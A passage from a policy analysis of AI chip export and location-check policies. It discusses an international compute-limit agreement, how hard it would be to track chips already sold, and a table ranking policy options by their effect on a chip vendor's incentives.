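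An agreement could reduce *S* itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and send new AI chips only to monitored data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Companies could still run existing models, so some demand for accelerators would remain, but vendors would lose sales for the largest training runs and sales to any customer without an approved site. These losses could leave a vendor much worse off even if it lost no customers to distrust.

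Barnett argues that new chips would be fairly easy to track because few factories make them, but that chips already sold would be harder to track. Governments might refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, or build up hidden stocks before an agreement began. If vendors thought such cheating likely, they would have to assume that some foreign competitors would not be following the same rules.

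Governments might also choose methods that require little from chipmakers, such as attaching separate monitoring devices to accelerators or relying on inspectors and interviews with staff. Chipmakers would then avoid much of the engineering cost, but any limit on training would still affect them.

### How the policies rank

The table ranks the policies by how much they could improve a vendor's position on location checks. The order is a judgement based on the model, since nobody has measured most of its terms.

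| Policy | Main term it changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Easier export approval | Raises *g* | BIS included a similar condition in the diffusion rule, then dropped the rule before companies had to comply |
| Uniform American mandate | Reduces the part of *d* lost to American rivals | CALEA bound competing carriers equally; untested for exported chips |
| Open designs and outside testing | Reduces *d* for all rivals | Shared security designs exist; their effect on foreign buyers' trust is untested |
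| International agreement | Reduces the part of *d* lost to foreign rivals, but may reduce *S* | Untested |
| Liability with a safe harbour | Raises *P* | Penalties exist; a safe harbour for chip diversion is untested |
| Government purchasing | Adds domestic profit to offset *d* | Failed to create a market for Clipper; untested for accelerators |
| Public funding | Reduces *C* | Worked for some CALEA equipment; too small to matter for location checks |

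Public funding would rank higher for features that need new silicon. An international agreement would rank higher if Huawei, which currently cannot meet demand in China, had enough spare chips to take many foreign customers.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement could become the first real test of *d*, because it forces non-American neoclouds to accept location checks but exempts other customers. If distrust is a serious problem, orders from those neoclouds should fall, and some of the business should move to AMD. But the remote-access rule took effect eleven days before Nvidia's announcement and hit many of the same companies, so it could also reduce their orders. Comparing only neoclouds that never served Chinese customers would give a clearer answer, but Nvidia would have to publish the figures.
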